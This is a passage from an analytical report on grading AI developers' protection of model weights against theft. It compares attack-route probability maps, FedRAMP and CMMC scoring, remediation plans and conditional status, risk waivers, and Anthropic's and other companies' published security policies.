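Researchers still use these methods. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) gives each step a probability derived from vulnerability ratings, login requirements and what attackers have shown they can do. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) describes a simpler "weakest adversary" metric, which rates a network by its easiest route alone. It also notes that graphs recording the state of the whole network at every point grow exponentially with the number of machines and flaws, which limits them to very small networks. An assessor of weight security can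 avoid this problem by drawing a few broad routes, but loses much detail.

### Threat-based scoring at FedRAMP

FedRAMP, the US program for approving cloud services, scores controls without mapping the routes an attacker could take. Its *Threat-Based Risk Profiling Methodology* (2022) scores them against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack methods. The scoring teams covered 686 pairings of an attacker's aim and a technique for achieving it.

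Experts rate each part of a control as limited, moderate or significant in how well it protects against a technique, detects it and helps the organization respond. FedRAMP weights protection at 0.4 and the other two at 0.3 each, then multiplies the sum by a value from a "heat map" that the cybersecurity agency CISA updates as threats change. For example, a control rated 1 for protection, 0.5 for detection and 0 for response against a technique with a heat value of 3 scores (0.4 + 0.15) × 3 = 1.65. The control's "protection value" is the sum of its scores for every technique, which is 83.88 for account management.

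The experts discussed their ratings until they agreed. Scoring an earlier version of the controls against a different catalog of just over 200 techniques had taken almost a year. So for the ATT&CK version, FedRAMP reused a published mapping of controls to techniques where it could. Such mappings need regular updating. FedRAMP used ATT&CK version 8.2, while the Center for Threat-Informed Defense now maps a cloud industry control list to version 17.1. GovRAMP, which vets cloud providers for state and local governments, also uses ATT&CK to score providers and to choose its 60 core controls.

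FedRAMP's values have a better basis than the Pentagon's three point values, because a critic can check which attacks a control is supposed to stop. But a control's sum grows with the number of attacks it affects, even if other controls affect the same attacks. Suppose two controls each stop the same fifty techniques, while a third is the only defense against one technique. The third gets the lowest value, though it is the only one of the three whose removal would leave a technique undefended.

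FedRAMP suggests that organizations could assess only the controls above a chosen protection value. For model weights, this could exclude the only control on one of the routes to the weights. The values also reflect threats to government cloud systems in general, where few attackers want one particular file.

The values can also have little effect on the final result. In FedRAMP's example of a capability score, an organization has implemented 73 percent of account management, 80 percent of separation of duties and 100 percent of least privilege. The combined score is 84 percent, the same as the plain average of the three.

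### The example developer's routes

For the example developer, suppose that 20 percent of attempts get past a control that is fully met and 60 percent get past one that is partly met. These are the values Singhal and Ou give to steps of high and medium difficulty, and there is no better evidence for them here. The developer's controls can then form three broad routes, described by RAND's categories of attack:

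| Route | RAND categories | Controls in the way | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intrusion | Unauthorized code, stolen credentials, undermining access control, bypassing the security system | Centralized storage (0.2), anomaly detection (0.2), second security layer (0.2) | 0.008 |
| Insider | Human intelligence | Restricted interfaces (0.6), multiparty authorization (0.2), insider threat program (0.6) | 0.072 |
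| Physical | Physical intrusion, isolated networks and intercepted signals | Guarded data centers (0.2), sweeps (0.6) | 0.12 |

An attacker who tries each route once succeeds on at least one with a probability of:

1 − (1 − 0.008)(1 − 0.072)(1 − 0.12) = 0.190

If the developer starts sweeping monthly, the physical route falls from 0.12 to 0.04 and the total to 0.116. If it instead restricts the research interfaces, the insider route falls from 0.072 to 0.024 and the total only to 0.148. The sweeps are therefore the better choice here, even though they were worth one point on the 5, 3 and 1 scale and restricting the interfaces was worth five.

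Finishing any half-met control cuts the chance of theft through its route by two-thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2, so the developer gains most by finishing one on its most open route. That is the physical route, because it has only two controls.

However, the map leaves something out. RAND's SL2 list requires encryption of stored weights, with the keys in a key management system, and the example developer meets every SL2 control. The encryption is missing from the map only because all twelve of the assessed controls come from SL3. Adding it as a third physical layer, at 0.2, lowers the physical route to 0.024 and reverses the ranking:

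| Change by the developer | Total, first map | Total, with encryption on the physical route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.190 | 0.102 |
| Sweeps every month | 0.116 | 0.087 |
| Interfaces restricted in research too | 0.148 | 0.055 |
| Insider threat program finished | 0.148 | 0.055 |

Now the interfaces are worth far more than the sweeps. The total has also fallen by almost half, although nothing at the company has changed. The reversal depends on how many physical attempts the encryption stops. If 60 percent got past it, the physical and insider routes would be equally open, and sweeps and interfaces would be worth the same.

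The insider route needs correcting as well. The value of 0.6 for the interfaces averages over five environments, but a dishonest researcher works in the one environment that has no restriction. The rule that two people must approve changes to sensitive code doesn't help much either, since a researcher who can already read the weights has no need to change any code. That leaves only the half-built insider program, and the chance on the insider route rises from 0.072 to 0.6. Without the encryption, the total becomes:

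1 − (1 − 0.008)(1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.12) = 0.651

Monthly sweeps would lower this only to 0.619, and finishing the insider program would lower it to 0.302. Restricting the research interfaces would lower it to 0.148, because researchers would then face the interface, the approval rule for changing its code, and the insider program.

The same developer scores 0.190, 0.102 and 0.651 on the three maps. Improving the sweeps would help most on the first map, and improving the interfaces would help most on the other two.

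### What RAND's scores can supply

RAND's 2024 report scores each attack vector from 1 to 5, and these scores can serve as rough probabilities. An assessor grading SL3 can use the OC3 scores to decide which vectors a route map must cover, since RAND treats only those above 1 as feasible. The scores also show roughly which vectors are easier for OC3 attackers.

The scores cannot show how well a control works, because they are based on a victim at SL1, while the example developer meets all of SL2 and most of its assessed SL3 controls. At most, an assessor could use the score as a starting value and multiply it by the share of attempts that get past the stronger controls. Bribery scores 4 for OC3, which corresponds to 60 to 80 percent. Multiplying that range by the 0.072 from the first map gives about 0.04 to 0.06 for the insider route.

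Even this calculation is doubtful. The 60 to 80 percent is the chance of getting closer to the weights, not of stealing them. RAND's estimates also account for whether the attacker can carry out any attacks that must come first, so multiplying the scores of successive vectors would count some obstacles twice. Each score describes the attacker in its class who is most capable at that vector, so a map that uses the OC3 scores throughout would describe an attacker who combines the best abilities of a criminal gang with those of an insider.

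Each score covers a range of probabilities, which adds more uncertainty. Two steps that each score 4 could have a combined chance of 0.36 to 0.64, and three steps that each score 3 could have a combined chance of 0.064 to 0.216.

RAND could not supply agreed values for the controls themselves because its experts disagreed about which ones matter most. For example, some experts called limits on how much data a server can release incredibly useful and said they need not hinder legitimate work much, while others said they were ineffective and would severely hinder it. The first group might estimate that 10 percent of attempts would get past such a limit, and the second 90 percent.

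Many of the experts independently stressed modern, well-implemented security foundations, because they help a security team control and monitor its systems and make other measures work better. These foundations do not fit on a route, but weak ones would worsen the values of many controls at once. If they raised the share of attempts that get past each fully met control from 0.2 to 0.3, the total on the first map would rise from 0.190 to 0.288. That is a bigger change than the developer could make by fixing any one of its three gaps.

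### RAND's 2026 material on matching controls to threats

Before mapping the routes for the whole of SL3, an assessor would have to match the 262 controls to the 31 vectors they address, because RAND's summary of its 2026 SL3 report does not do this.

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, covers AI systems in general, from design to operation. It comes closer to a ready-made mapping because it lists controls for model weights beside the threats each one mitigates. For example, storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices addresses model theft, model stealing, supply chain attacks and model extraction.

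The threats come from two lists, one by OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, and the other by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a part of the guide, ranks the controls for each phase of a system's life by a weighted sum of the threats they address. RAND offers this ranking as a starting point and notes that an organization's risks may differ. RAND's *Risk Assessment and Security Control Prioritization Tool* accompanies the guide and gives advice based on the user's answers about their system.

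This is useful for a security team deciding what to do next, but it would be a poor way to grade a developer against SL3. The guide does not assign its controls to SL1 through SL5, and Hodgson and colleagues say it does not aim to replace compliance frameworks. A weighted sum over these threats also has the same weakness as FedRAMP's, and it adds some double counting. Model theft, model stealing and model extraction all end with someone else having the model, so a control that addresses all three could get credit three times for preventing much the same harm. The threats also do not distinguish a bribed employee from an outside intruder, though stopping each takes different controls.

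### Objections to the arithmetic

The three controls on the outside route let through only 0.008 of attempts if each one fails separately. But suppose there is a 5 percent chance that one event, such as the loss of an administrator's account, disables all three. The chance on that route becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.058

This is about seven times higher and raises the total on the first map from 0.190 to 0.230. Treating layers as independent can make an assessor far too confident. If the eight layers in RAND's SL5 list were independent and each stopped only half of all attempts, an attacker would get through all of them about once in 256 tries, yet RAND makes its weakest claim for that level. An assessor should look for anything two controls share, such as an administrator, a supplier or a login system, and count controls that could fail together as one layer.

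Someone also has to make up the probabilities. Critics have said that using probabilities breaks a basic rule of measurement, which is that values should be specific and unambiguous. Wang and colleagues reply that each probability has a plain meaning, the share of attackers reaching a step who can and will complete it. An assessor would therefore know what to count, but nobody has counted it for attempts to steal model weights. Idika noted in *Characterizing and aggregating attack graph-based security metric* that researchers had proposed several such metrics without analyzing how they respond to security incidents.

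Swiler and Phillips allowed for either costs or probabilities. RAND warns that the full cost of developing an attack overstates what a state pays for each use, because states build capabilities once and use them many times. Costs may therefore be no easier to estimate than probabilities.

One reply is to use ranges and check whether the decision changes. If 10 percent of attempts get past a met control and 50 percent past a partly met one, the first map's total is 0.075. With 30 and 70 percent, it is 0.344. The total is therefore almost meaningless as a probability of theft, but the ranking depends much less on the values chosen. On the first map, the insider route has the same mix of controls as the physical route plus one more partly met control, so it is always less open. Sweeps come first whenever all met controls share one value and all partly met controls share another, higher one.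 With encryption on the physical route, the interfaces come first under the same condition. An assessor can better defend a report of which improvement helps most, and whether that holds across the range, than a figure of 19 percent.

Evidence can also replace some of the guesses. The example developer has already had an elite outside team simulate an attack. If that team got past the anomaly detection in six of ten independent tries, an assessor would have little reason to keep the guess of 0.2.

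Routes missing from the map are harder to deal with. RAND assumes that some attackers, particularly states, have vectors still unknown to security experts. Suppose there is an unknown route with a 10 percent chance of success. The total on the first map rises to 0.271, but the ranking of the three fixes stays the same if none of them affects that route, because the extra route reduces every fix's gain by 10 percent. The map would still undervalue broad measures. It assigns no value to compromise assessment, which might detect a thief who came by an unexpected route, or to red-teaming, NIST SP 800-171 or the software inventory.

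The three-route map also leaves out two known categories, suppliers and AI-specific attacks. Of the twelve controls, only the software inventory deals mainly with suppliers. Adding a supplier route with only that control, at 0.2, would raise the total to 0.352.

A developer that draws its own map can improve its score without improving its security. It could leave out a route, or count a guard and a lock as two layers where an assessor would count one. Counting the guarded data centers as two layers would cut the physical route from 0.12 to 0.024, as much as adding encryption would. The commissioner should fix one map for all developers in advance, as with the figures in the determination statements, and an outsider should decide any request for an extra route or layer.

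### Using the map without the probabilities

Most of the value of a route map survives if the assessor throws away the numbers and counts the fully met, independent controls on each route. The example developer passes RAND's SL3 item on two independent security layers, but its second layer stands in the way of an outside intruder, and the mark does not cover other routes. A stricter reading would require two strong layers on every route:

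| Route | Strong layers now | With monthly sweeps | With the insider program finished | With research interfaces restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intrusion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical, with encryption | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Researcher with access to the weights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Of the three improvements, only restricting the research interfaces gives every route two strong layers. This is a good reason to make that restriction a must-pass control, and it supports the earlier test of whether a missing control opens a route that no other strong control blocks. The quarterly sweeps can stay in the ordinary score if the encryption is sound. If the encryption proved weak, the physical route would have one strong layer and the sweeps would become must-pass too.

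An assessor still has to judge whether two layers are independent and whether a control does anything on a given route. Encryption, for instance, protects weights on a stolen drive much better than weights that a machine is using. But if two assessors disagree about these judgments, they can settle the matter by looking at how the systems work, which is harder when one has guessed 0.2 and the other 0.3.

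Counting layers treats a barely adequate control the same as an excellent one, so it is too crude for comparing two developers that both have at least two layers on every route. It also works only if the map includes controls from the lower levels. One of the twelve controls covers the supplier route, but SL2 also requires a review of suppliers' security, which the example developer carries out. The assessor would have to read that review to judge whether it is good enough to count as a strong layer against a criminal gang.

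## Remediation plans and provisional credit

Restricting the research interfaces is probably the most valuable improvement the example developer can make, but it could take months. The developer might give its assessor a dated plan for the work and ask to be graded SL3 in the meantime. A plan does not stop anyone from copying the weights today, so the assessor has to decide whether it earns any credit.

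### What a plan of action contains

In US government practice, a plan of action describes the gap, names someone responsible for closing it, lists the people and money needed, and sets dated milestones and a completion date. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, gives its staff examples of good and bad milestones. If a system's vulnerability scans miss some machines, CMS rejects a single milestone to "ensure" that they cover everything. It prefers five dated steps spread across five months, starting with a review of the inventory and ending with a scan that staff compare against the inventory, and an outsider can check whether each step has happened.

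CMS allows 15 days to fix a critical weakness, 30 days for a high-risk one, 90 for a moderate one and 365 for a low one. The period starts when someone finds the weakness, so writing the plan late doesn't extend the deadline. Once CMS has reported the plan to the White House budget office, the team cannot change the original date. If the team misses that date, the plan's status becomes "Delayed", and the team must add a new estimate and a reason, so readers can see how late the work is.

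The example developer's plan for its research interfaces could look like this:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gap | Researchers can read and copy the full weights |
| Owner | Head of research infrastructure |
| Resources | Six engineers for six months; budget already approved |
| Day 14 | List every tool and person that reads the weights directly |
| Day 90 | Open a server that runs researchers' code but releases very little data |
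| Day 150 | Move all debugging and interpretability work to that server |
| Day 180 | Remove direct read access; an outside tester tries to copy the weights |

The budget entry matters because CMS lets teams rely on existing money, money moved from elsewhere, or money they still have to request. A date that depends on money not yet requested is much less certain, and an assessor should say so.

### Conditional status under CMMC

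The Defense Department gives contractors no points for having a plan, but it allows some of them to hold a conditional CMMC status while they finish the work. A contractor can win a contract with that status (Federal Register, 2025). The score therefore still reflects the gap, but the contractor gets some of the benefits of having closed it.

The rule, as eCFR reproduces it, sets three conditions at Level 2:

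- The score divided by the number of requirements is at least 0.8, which means 88 out of 110.
- Every gap in the plan is worth one point, except that a contractor may include encryption that works but has not passed FIPS testing, which costs three.
- The plan includes none of six named requirements: the security plan itself, control of external connections, control of public information, escorts for visitors, logs of physical access, and management of physical access.

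A contractor can have at most 22 open gaps. It cannot put a half-finished rollout of multifactor authentication in its remediation plan, because that gap still lowers the score by three points, even with the partial credit the scoring method gives.

The point limit already keeps the more heavily weighted requirements out of remediation plans, so the named list matters for requirements that the limit would let through. The department apparently thought its point values did not identify everything a contractor should have from the start. At Level 3, all 24 requirements are worth one point, so only the named list determines which ones cannot be left for later. A contractor must meet at least 20 of the 24, including all seven on the list, among them a security operations center and an incident response team.

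The department does not allow remediation plans at Level 1, and a contractor must close its Level 2 plan before a Level 3 assessment starts. Provisional credit therefore applies to only one level at a time. An assessor could follow the same rule by refusing conditional SL3 to any developer with an open gap at SL1 or SL2.

The contractor has 180 days to pass a closeout assessment, which covers only the requirements it had not met. If it fails, the conditional status expires. Under *Subpart 204.75* of the defense acquisition rules, the status is current only if the contractor's compliance has not changed since the status date and an official has affirmed this.

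A contractor that assessed itself also carries out its own closeout. Independent certification has been suspended since July 2026, so many contractors will do this. A developer that did the same would be judging whether it had kept its own promise, so an assessor of weight security should insist on doing the closeout. The assessor should also look for problems beyond the original gap. For example, moving researchers to a new server could create a copy of the weights that is missing from the original inventory.

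### FedRAMP's deadlines

FedRAMP instead sets deadlines that depend on the danger for the cloud services it approves. Under its older process, providers scanned their systems monthly and had 30 days to address high-risk findings, according to *FedRAMP 20x Just Closed the Cadence Gap. CSPs Have Months, Not Years* (Litoborski, 2026), a blog post from a compliance software vendor. FedRAMP released the first version of the replacement process in September 2025, according to the version history in its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2025).

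The current version, FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), sets maximum times that depend on a weakness's potential impact, whether an attacker is likely to be able to exploit it, and whether it is reachable from the internet. The times also vary among four classes of certification. These are the figures for Class B and for Class D, which has the shortest deadlines:

| Potential impact | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet (B / D) | Likely exploitable, not reachable (B / D) | Not likely exploitable (B / D) |
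|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 4 days / 12 hours | 8 days / 1 day | 32 days / 8 days |
| 4 | 8 days / 2 days | 32 days / 8 days | 64 days / 32 days |
| 3 | 32 days / 8 days | 64 days / 16 days | 192 days / 64 days |
| 2 | 96 days / 24 days | 160 days / 96 days | 192 days / 192 days |

FedRAMP says providers "should" meet these deadlines, which is weaker than the "must" it uses for tracking and responding to weaknesses. A provider can also meet a deadline by reducing a weakness's potential impact to a lower rating. FedRAMP calls this mitigation, and uses "remediation" only for eliminating the weakness entirely.

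FedRAMP's transition to its new rules includes a form of provisional credit. It had planned to make the rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After the cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to speed up security updates, FedRAMP (2026) moved the deadline up to December 7, 2026, and the end of the grace period to March 7, 2027. A provider that is not ready can keep its certification during those three months under a corrective action plan, but every agency receives notice of it. If the provider is still not ready after that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

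For weight security, the most useful idea here is to set separate deadlines for reducing a danger and for ending it. If an assessor gave the example developer's research gap the highest impact rating and judged it exploitable but not reachable from the internet, FedRAMP's figures would allow one to eight days to reduce the danger, depending on the class. In that time the developer could cut the number of people who can copy the weights, though it could not rebuild its research environment.

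### How reliably organizations finish the work

Conditional status depends on sound remediation plans, and federal agencies have a mixed record with theirs. In OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025), the inspector general of the US government's personnel agency found more than 740 partly or wholly unsatisfied controls across 35 systems. The agency had only 208 plans open. One plan can cover several related gaps, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

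Other audits describe gaps that persist despite repeated warnings. Doyle's (2025) *Audit finds Interior computers vulnerable to hacking* reports that the Interior Department's inspector general found a "high number of unresolved critical and high impact vulnerabilities". MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance But Agency Disagrees* covers a July 2026 audit with similar findings at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA replied that the auditors had not captured the current state of its program, which may be true, since the audit was for fiscal year 2025.

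These findings suggest that an assessor should not treat a plan as nearly as good as the finished control. They do not show how often plans are completed on time, and government agencies with thousands of old systems may be slower than an AI company with one file to protect.

There is also a little evidence about deadlines. After the Pentagon suspended independent CMMC certification, 21.9 percent of the contractors in Redspin's survey said they had delayed certification or significantly slowed their work, according to MeriTalk. The suspension changed when an outsider would check their security, but not their duty to protect government information. Some would probably have fallen behind anyway, and Redspin has an interest in the finding because it sells assessments. Still, the result fits the common-sense view that people are more likely to finish work on time when missing the deadline has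 consequences.

### Three ways to treat an open gap

An assessor can refuse credit until the developer closes the gap, grant a conditional level that expires, or grant the full level and disclose the gap.

| Treatment | Effect on the developer's incentives | Exposure of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| No credit until closed | Strong reason to finish, but also to argue that the gap does not exist; no reward for partial progress | Gap may stay open, but the developer cannot use the level to justify holding more dangerous weights |
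| Conditional level with an expiry date | Strong reason to finish by the date, provided that expiry has a real cost | Developer may hold more dangerous weights behind an open gap for up to the length of the condition |
| Full level with disclosure | Little reason to finish unless readers object | Same as the conditional level, but with no end date |

The weights a developer already has are equally exposed whichever grade the assessor gives, but the grade can affect what the developer trains next. Some developers have promised to reach a security level before they train a model with certain abilities. If the assessor refuses credit, such a developer has to close the gap first, so the more dangerous weights do not exist while the gap is open. A conditional level would let training go ahead, and a thief who took the new weights on day 100 would keep them even if the developer met its deadline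 on day 180.

The argument for refusing credit is strong, but refusal would force a developer with one minor gap to halt a large project over something it could fix in a month. That gives the developer a reason to conceal the gap or choose a lenient assessor. Conditional status removes some of that temptation because admitting a small gap has milder consequences.

A commissioner could also limit what a conditional level allows. The developer might continue working with its existing models, but not start training the model for which it promised SL3. This would still reward honesty while reducing what a thief could take.

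A 180-day condition is also long enough for a complete operation by RAND's OC3 attackers, who have several months for one and whom SL3 should stop. If a conditional SL3 covered an unprotected route to the weights, those attackers could succeed while the developer still held the grade.

Expiry has no effect unless someone decides in advance what happens on day 181. A defense contractor loses a status it needs for contracts, but an AI developer might lose only a label unless its own policy or a regulator attaches a consequence, such as suspending research access to the weights. The commissioner should also bar the developer from including the same gap in a second plan. The CMMC section on plans does not specify whether a contractor can follow one expired conditional status with another, and a developer that could renew indefinitely would have full credit in practice.

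Full credit with disclosure works best for short interruptions, such as a broken sensor that staff are replacing this week. It works poorly for the research interfaces, because disclosure doesn't make the weights harder to copy. Publishing the details would also help thieves find the weakness, but disclosing them only to the commissioner would remove most of the public pressure to fix it.

### When to require interim measures

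An interim measure reduces the danger while the permanent work continues. CMS requires compensating controls for weaknesses that government auditors find, until staff have fixed them or reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For model weights, it seems reasonable to require an interim measure whenever a gap leaves a route to the weights with no strong control on it. The same test identifies must-pass controls. Under this test, the example developer needs an interim measure for its research interfaces, but not for its quarterly sweeps as long as guards and encryption protect the machines.

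The timing of the measure makes a large difference. Suppose that 20 researchers can copy the weights, the most that RAND's SL3 allows. Suppose also that each has a 1 percent chance, over six months, of taking a bribe or losing control of their account to a thief. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one researcher gives a thief access is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent

If the developer cuts the list to five researchers on the first day, the chance falls to about 5 percent. If it waits until day 90, the chance is about 12 percent. The 1 percent is invented, but with any similarly small figure, waiting three months loses about half of the benefit. The assessor should therefore grant conditional status only once the measure is working, rather than accept it as the plan's first milestone.

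However, cutting the list would take away access that 15 researchers use for their work. They could move to the isolated network that RAND accepts as one of its interface designs, or use a smaller model until the new server is ready. If the developer says neither is possible, the assessor learns that the gap will be harder to close than the plan suggests.

The control remains unmet under an interim measure because five researchers could still copy the weights. It will be met once the developer has restricted every research interface and an outsider has tested the result.

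### The example developer under CMMC-style rules

The example developer could reach 81 percent of the available points on the 5, 3 and 1 scale if its assessor accepted the substitute for monthly sweeps and deducted only three points for the interfaces. That is above 80 percent, but the developer would still not qualify for conditional SL3 because two five-point controls, the restricted interfaces and the insider threat program, remain open. Even with the smaller deduction, the interfaces could not go into a remediation plan, because a three-point gap is also too large and the department's only exception is for encryption. The developer would also fail the score test if the commissioner used the department's arithmetic, which gives it 4 out of 12.

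If the developer instead closed both five-point gaps and left only the quarterly sweeps unfixed, it would earn 41 of 42 points, or 11 out of 12 on the department's scale. The sweeps are worth one point, so the developer could have conditional SL3 while it moved to a monthly schedule.

| Gaps still open | Share of points | Conditional SL3? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 73.8 percent | No |
| Interfaces and insider program, with the substitute and smaller deduction | 81.0 percent | No |
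| Insider program and sweeps | 85.7 percent | No |
| Sweeps only | 97.6 percent | Yes |

The rule thus allows time for the monthly sweeps, which the developer could start within weeks, but not for the interfaces, which may take the whole 180 days. This is defensible because the slow gaps here are also the dangerous ones, though conditional status would not help the developer through the hardest part of the work. A commissioner who wanted to help could publish the developer's progress against the milestones while keeping its grade at SL2.

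A fixed limit also works poorly for recurring controls. RAND asks for screening every six months. If the developer screens everyone on the first day of a 180-day period, the second round falls due a day or more after the deadline, so the assessor would have to close the gap after one round or extend the limit. Monthly sweeps cause a milder version of the problem, because the determination statement on punctuality covers twelve months and the developer would have about six months of records. The plan should specify in advance how much evidence will close the gap. Three consecutive on-time sweeps seem sufficient for that control, provided that the next annual assessment checks the full year.

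### Gaps that take years

RAND expects a developer to install all the SL3 controls on RAND's 2026 list within six to twelve months, so 180 days is a reasonable time to finish the last few. At SL4 and SL5, closing the remaining gaps may require buildings that do not exist or chips that another company has yet to design. RAND called in 2024 for investments "starting today" to meet later security needs, and the SL5 draft concentrates on this work because developers cannot do it at short notice.

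Thiergart and colleagues give the example of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, where the protection that isolates a model's data in memory relies on the computer's main processor. The draft calls for the AI chip to control that protection independently. A developer cannot fix this with a 180-day plan, because it has to influence the chip maker's design of its next product and then wait for delivery.

If the 180-day limit applied to gaps that take long projects to close, every developer would fail and conditional status would be useless. Extending the limit to three years would be worse, because a developer could claim SL5 for three years based only on a construction contract. It seems better to give long projects no provisional level and to report them separately, with milestones no more than six months apart that an outsider can verify. For a secure building, these might be a signed contract, approved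 plans, a completed shell and a passed inspection.

One objection to withholding credit for unfinished work is that developers will put off expensive upgrades if these earn them nothing for years. Reporting progress separately from the grade partly addresses this, since a customer or regulator could see that one SL3 developer had started on SL4 and another had not. A regulator could also require particular milestones by particular dates. Neither approach requires anyone to count unfinished work as protection.

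Conditional status could become useful again near the end of a long project. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, which is close to CMMC's 180-day limit. A developer that had finished its buildings and installed its hardware might be able to promise the rest within that limit. Before granting the status, the assessor should inspect the finished parts and ask which remaining steps depend on other companies, because a late supplier could use up the whole period.

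## Waivers and accepted risks

A developer may decide not to close a gap. The example developer could conclude that screening staff every six months costs too much, offer neither a substitute nor a completion date, and have its chief executive sign a statement accepting the risk. The assessor then has to decide how that statement affects the grade.

### How a US agency accepts a risk

Under NIST's *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2* (2018), a federal agency should not put a system into operation until an authorizing official has approved it in writing. This is a senior official who takes responsibility for running the system at an acceptable level of risk. The official reviews the security plan, the assessors' findings and the plan of action for unmet controls, then decides whether the system may operate. Staff can do the preparation, but the official cannot delegate the decision or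 the signature. By approving the system, the official accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the existing controls in place.

The approval usually has conditions and an end date. According to the glossary of AppViewX, a security vendor, the official sets the end date, and an organization can drop it if its monitoring gives the official enough information. Significant changes need a new decision. ATO Pathways, an online guide to the federal controls, reproduces FedRAMP guidance requiring cloud providers to describe any change that would affect risk, so that the official can approve and accept it.

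The signature does not change the assessors' findings. If they marked ten controls unmet, all ten stay unmet while the system runs.

FedRAMP's older process let a cloud provider file a deviation request for a weakness in its system. The provider could claim that the finding was a false positive, that its other defenses made the weakness less dangerous than its rating suggested, or that a fix would break the service. FedRAMP did not accept the last claim for a high-risk weakness, so the provider had to reduce the danger first.

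The Pentagon's CMMC program allows "enduring exceptions" for specialized equipment such as medical devices or test machines.

| Procedure | What the organization claims | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Federal authorization | The remaining risk is acceptable | Control stays unmet; the system may run |
| FedRAMP false positive | The weakness does not exist | Finding closed |
| FedRAMP risk adjustment | Other defenses reduce the danger | Finding stays open with a lower rating |
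| FedRAMP operational requirement | A fix would break the service | Finding stays open as an approved deviation |
| CMMC enduring exception | This equipment cannot comply | Requirement counts as met; no points lost |

CMMC is the most lenient of these. Giving full marks for an exception is reasonable when it covers an old test bench that cannot run modern login software, because otherwise the contractor could never reach the maximum score of 110. But an AI developer's exception might cover a research cluster that holds the weights, and full marks there would hide the company's most important security gap.

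### The attackers Anthropic left out

AI developers accept risks under policies they write themselves, and Anthropic has published more about these decisions than most developers. It first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic said that month that the security part of ASL-3 protects weights against non-state attackers.

Anthropic also narrowed the standard that month. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but on May 14 it excluded all sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic made the change because the weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) than through theft.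 It also thought that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Under this definition, a researcher who works with the weights every day is outside the scope of ASL-3, even if they know little about hacking. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop such researchers, so a developer could meet ASL-3 in full and still lack the protection against insiders that SL3 requires.

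The February report also excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It explained that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states takes investment "beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025 Anthropic had argued that its models did not warrant protection against such insiders. Both statements could be true, but Anthropic acknowledged a shortfall only in the February report.

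Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a comprehensive rewrite, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The July edition recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's own plan for such models is protection at least as strong as ASL-3. The company says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It publishes both sets of measures in one table, so readers can see the difference. Because Anthropic never adopted SL4 as a requirement, it does not need a waiver to fall short of it.

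State attackers with novel attack chains and sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, according to a security blogger's account (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that bar. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at Anthropic and OpenAI, said the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to a December *Financial Times* report relayed by Free Press Journal (2026).

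The August report also weakens the May 2025 argument that jailbreaks are a likelier route to an unguarded model than theft. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as better safeguards and customer checks close off other routes, so the argument gets weaker as Anthropic gets better at stopping jailbreaks. The models have also changed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) pointed to an internal model more capable than any Anthropic had released and wrote that its theft would be "extremely bad".

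### Who approves exceptions at four developers

The four policies below cover decisions to proceed with a model despite some remaining risk, but none appears to have a procedure for waiving an individual security control. The OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta entries describe the frameworks those companies published in 2025.

| Company and policy date | Who decides | Who else learns of it | What the public sees |
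|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees | A risk report every three to six months, with redactions disclosed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | The board's safety committee; the board can reverse a decision | An acknowledgment if OpenAI relaxes safeguards because a rival lacks them |
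| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Internal governance bodies | Government authorities, as an aim, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | No promise to publish exceptions |
| Meta, February 2025 | Senior company leaders | No outside body named | No promise to publish exceptions |

For its most dangerous category of model, Meta's framework calls for protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". If Meta found a measure too expensive, the framework would no longer require it, so Meta would not need a waiver.

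Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that elects some of the company's directors. The board and the trust normally receive a risk report after the two executives have approved it. The board and the trust have to approve it themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

Anthropic also promises to track noteworthy departures from the protections it describes, generally by reporting them in the next risk report. Reports can be six months apart, and each may omit events from the 30 days before publication, so outsiders might not learn of a departure until about seven months after it began.

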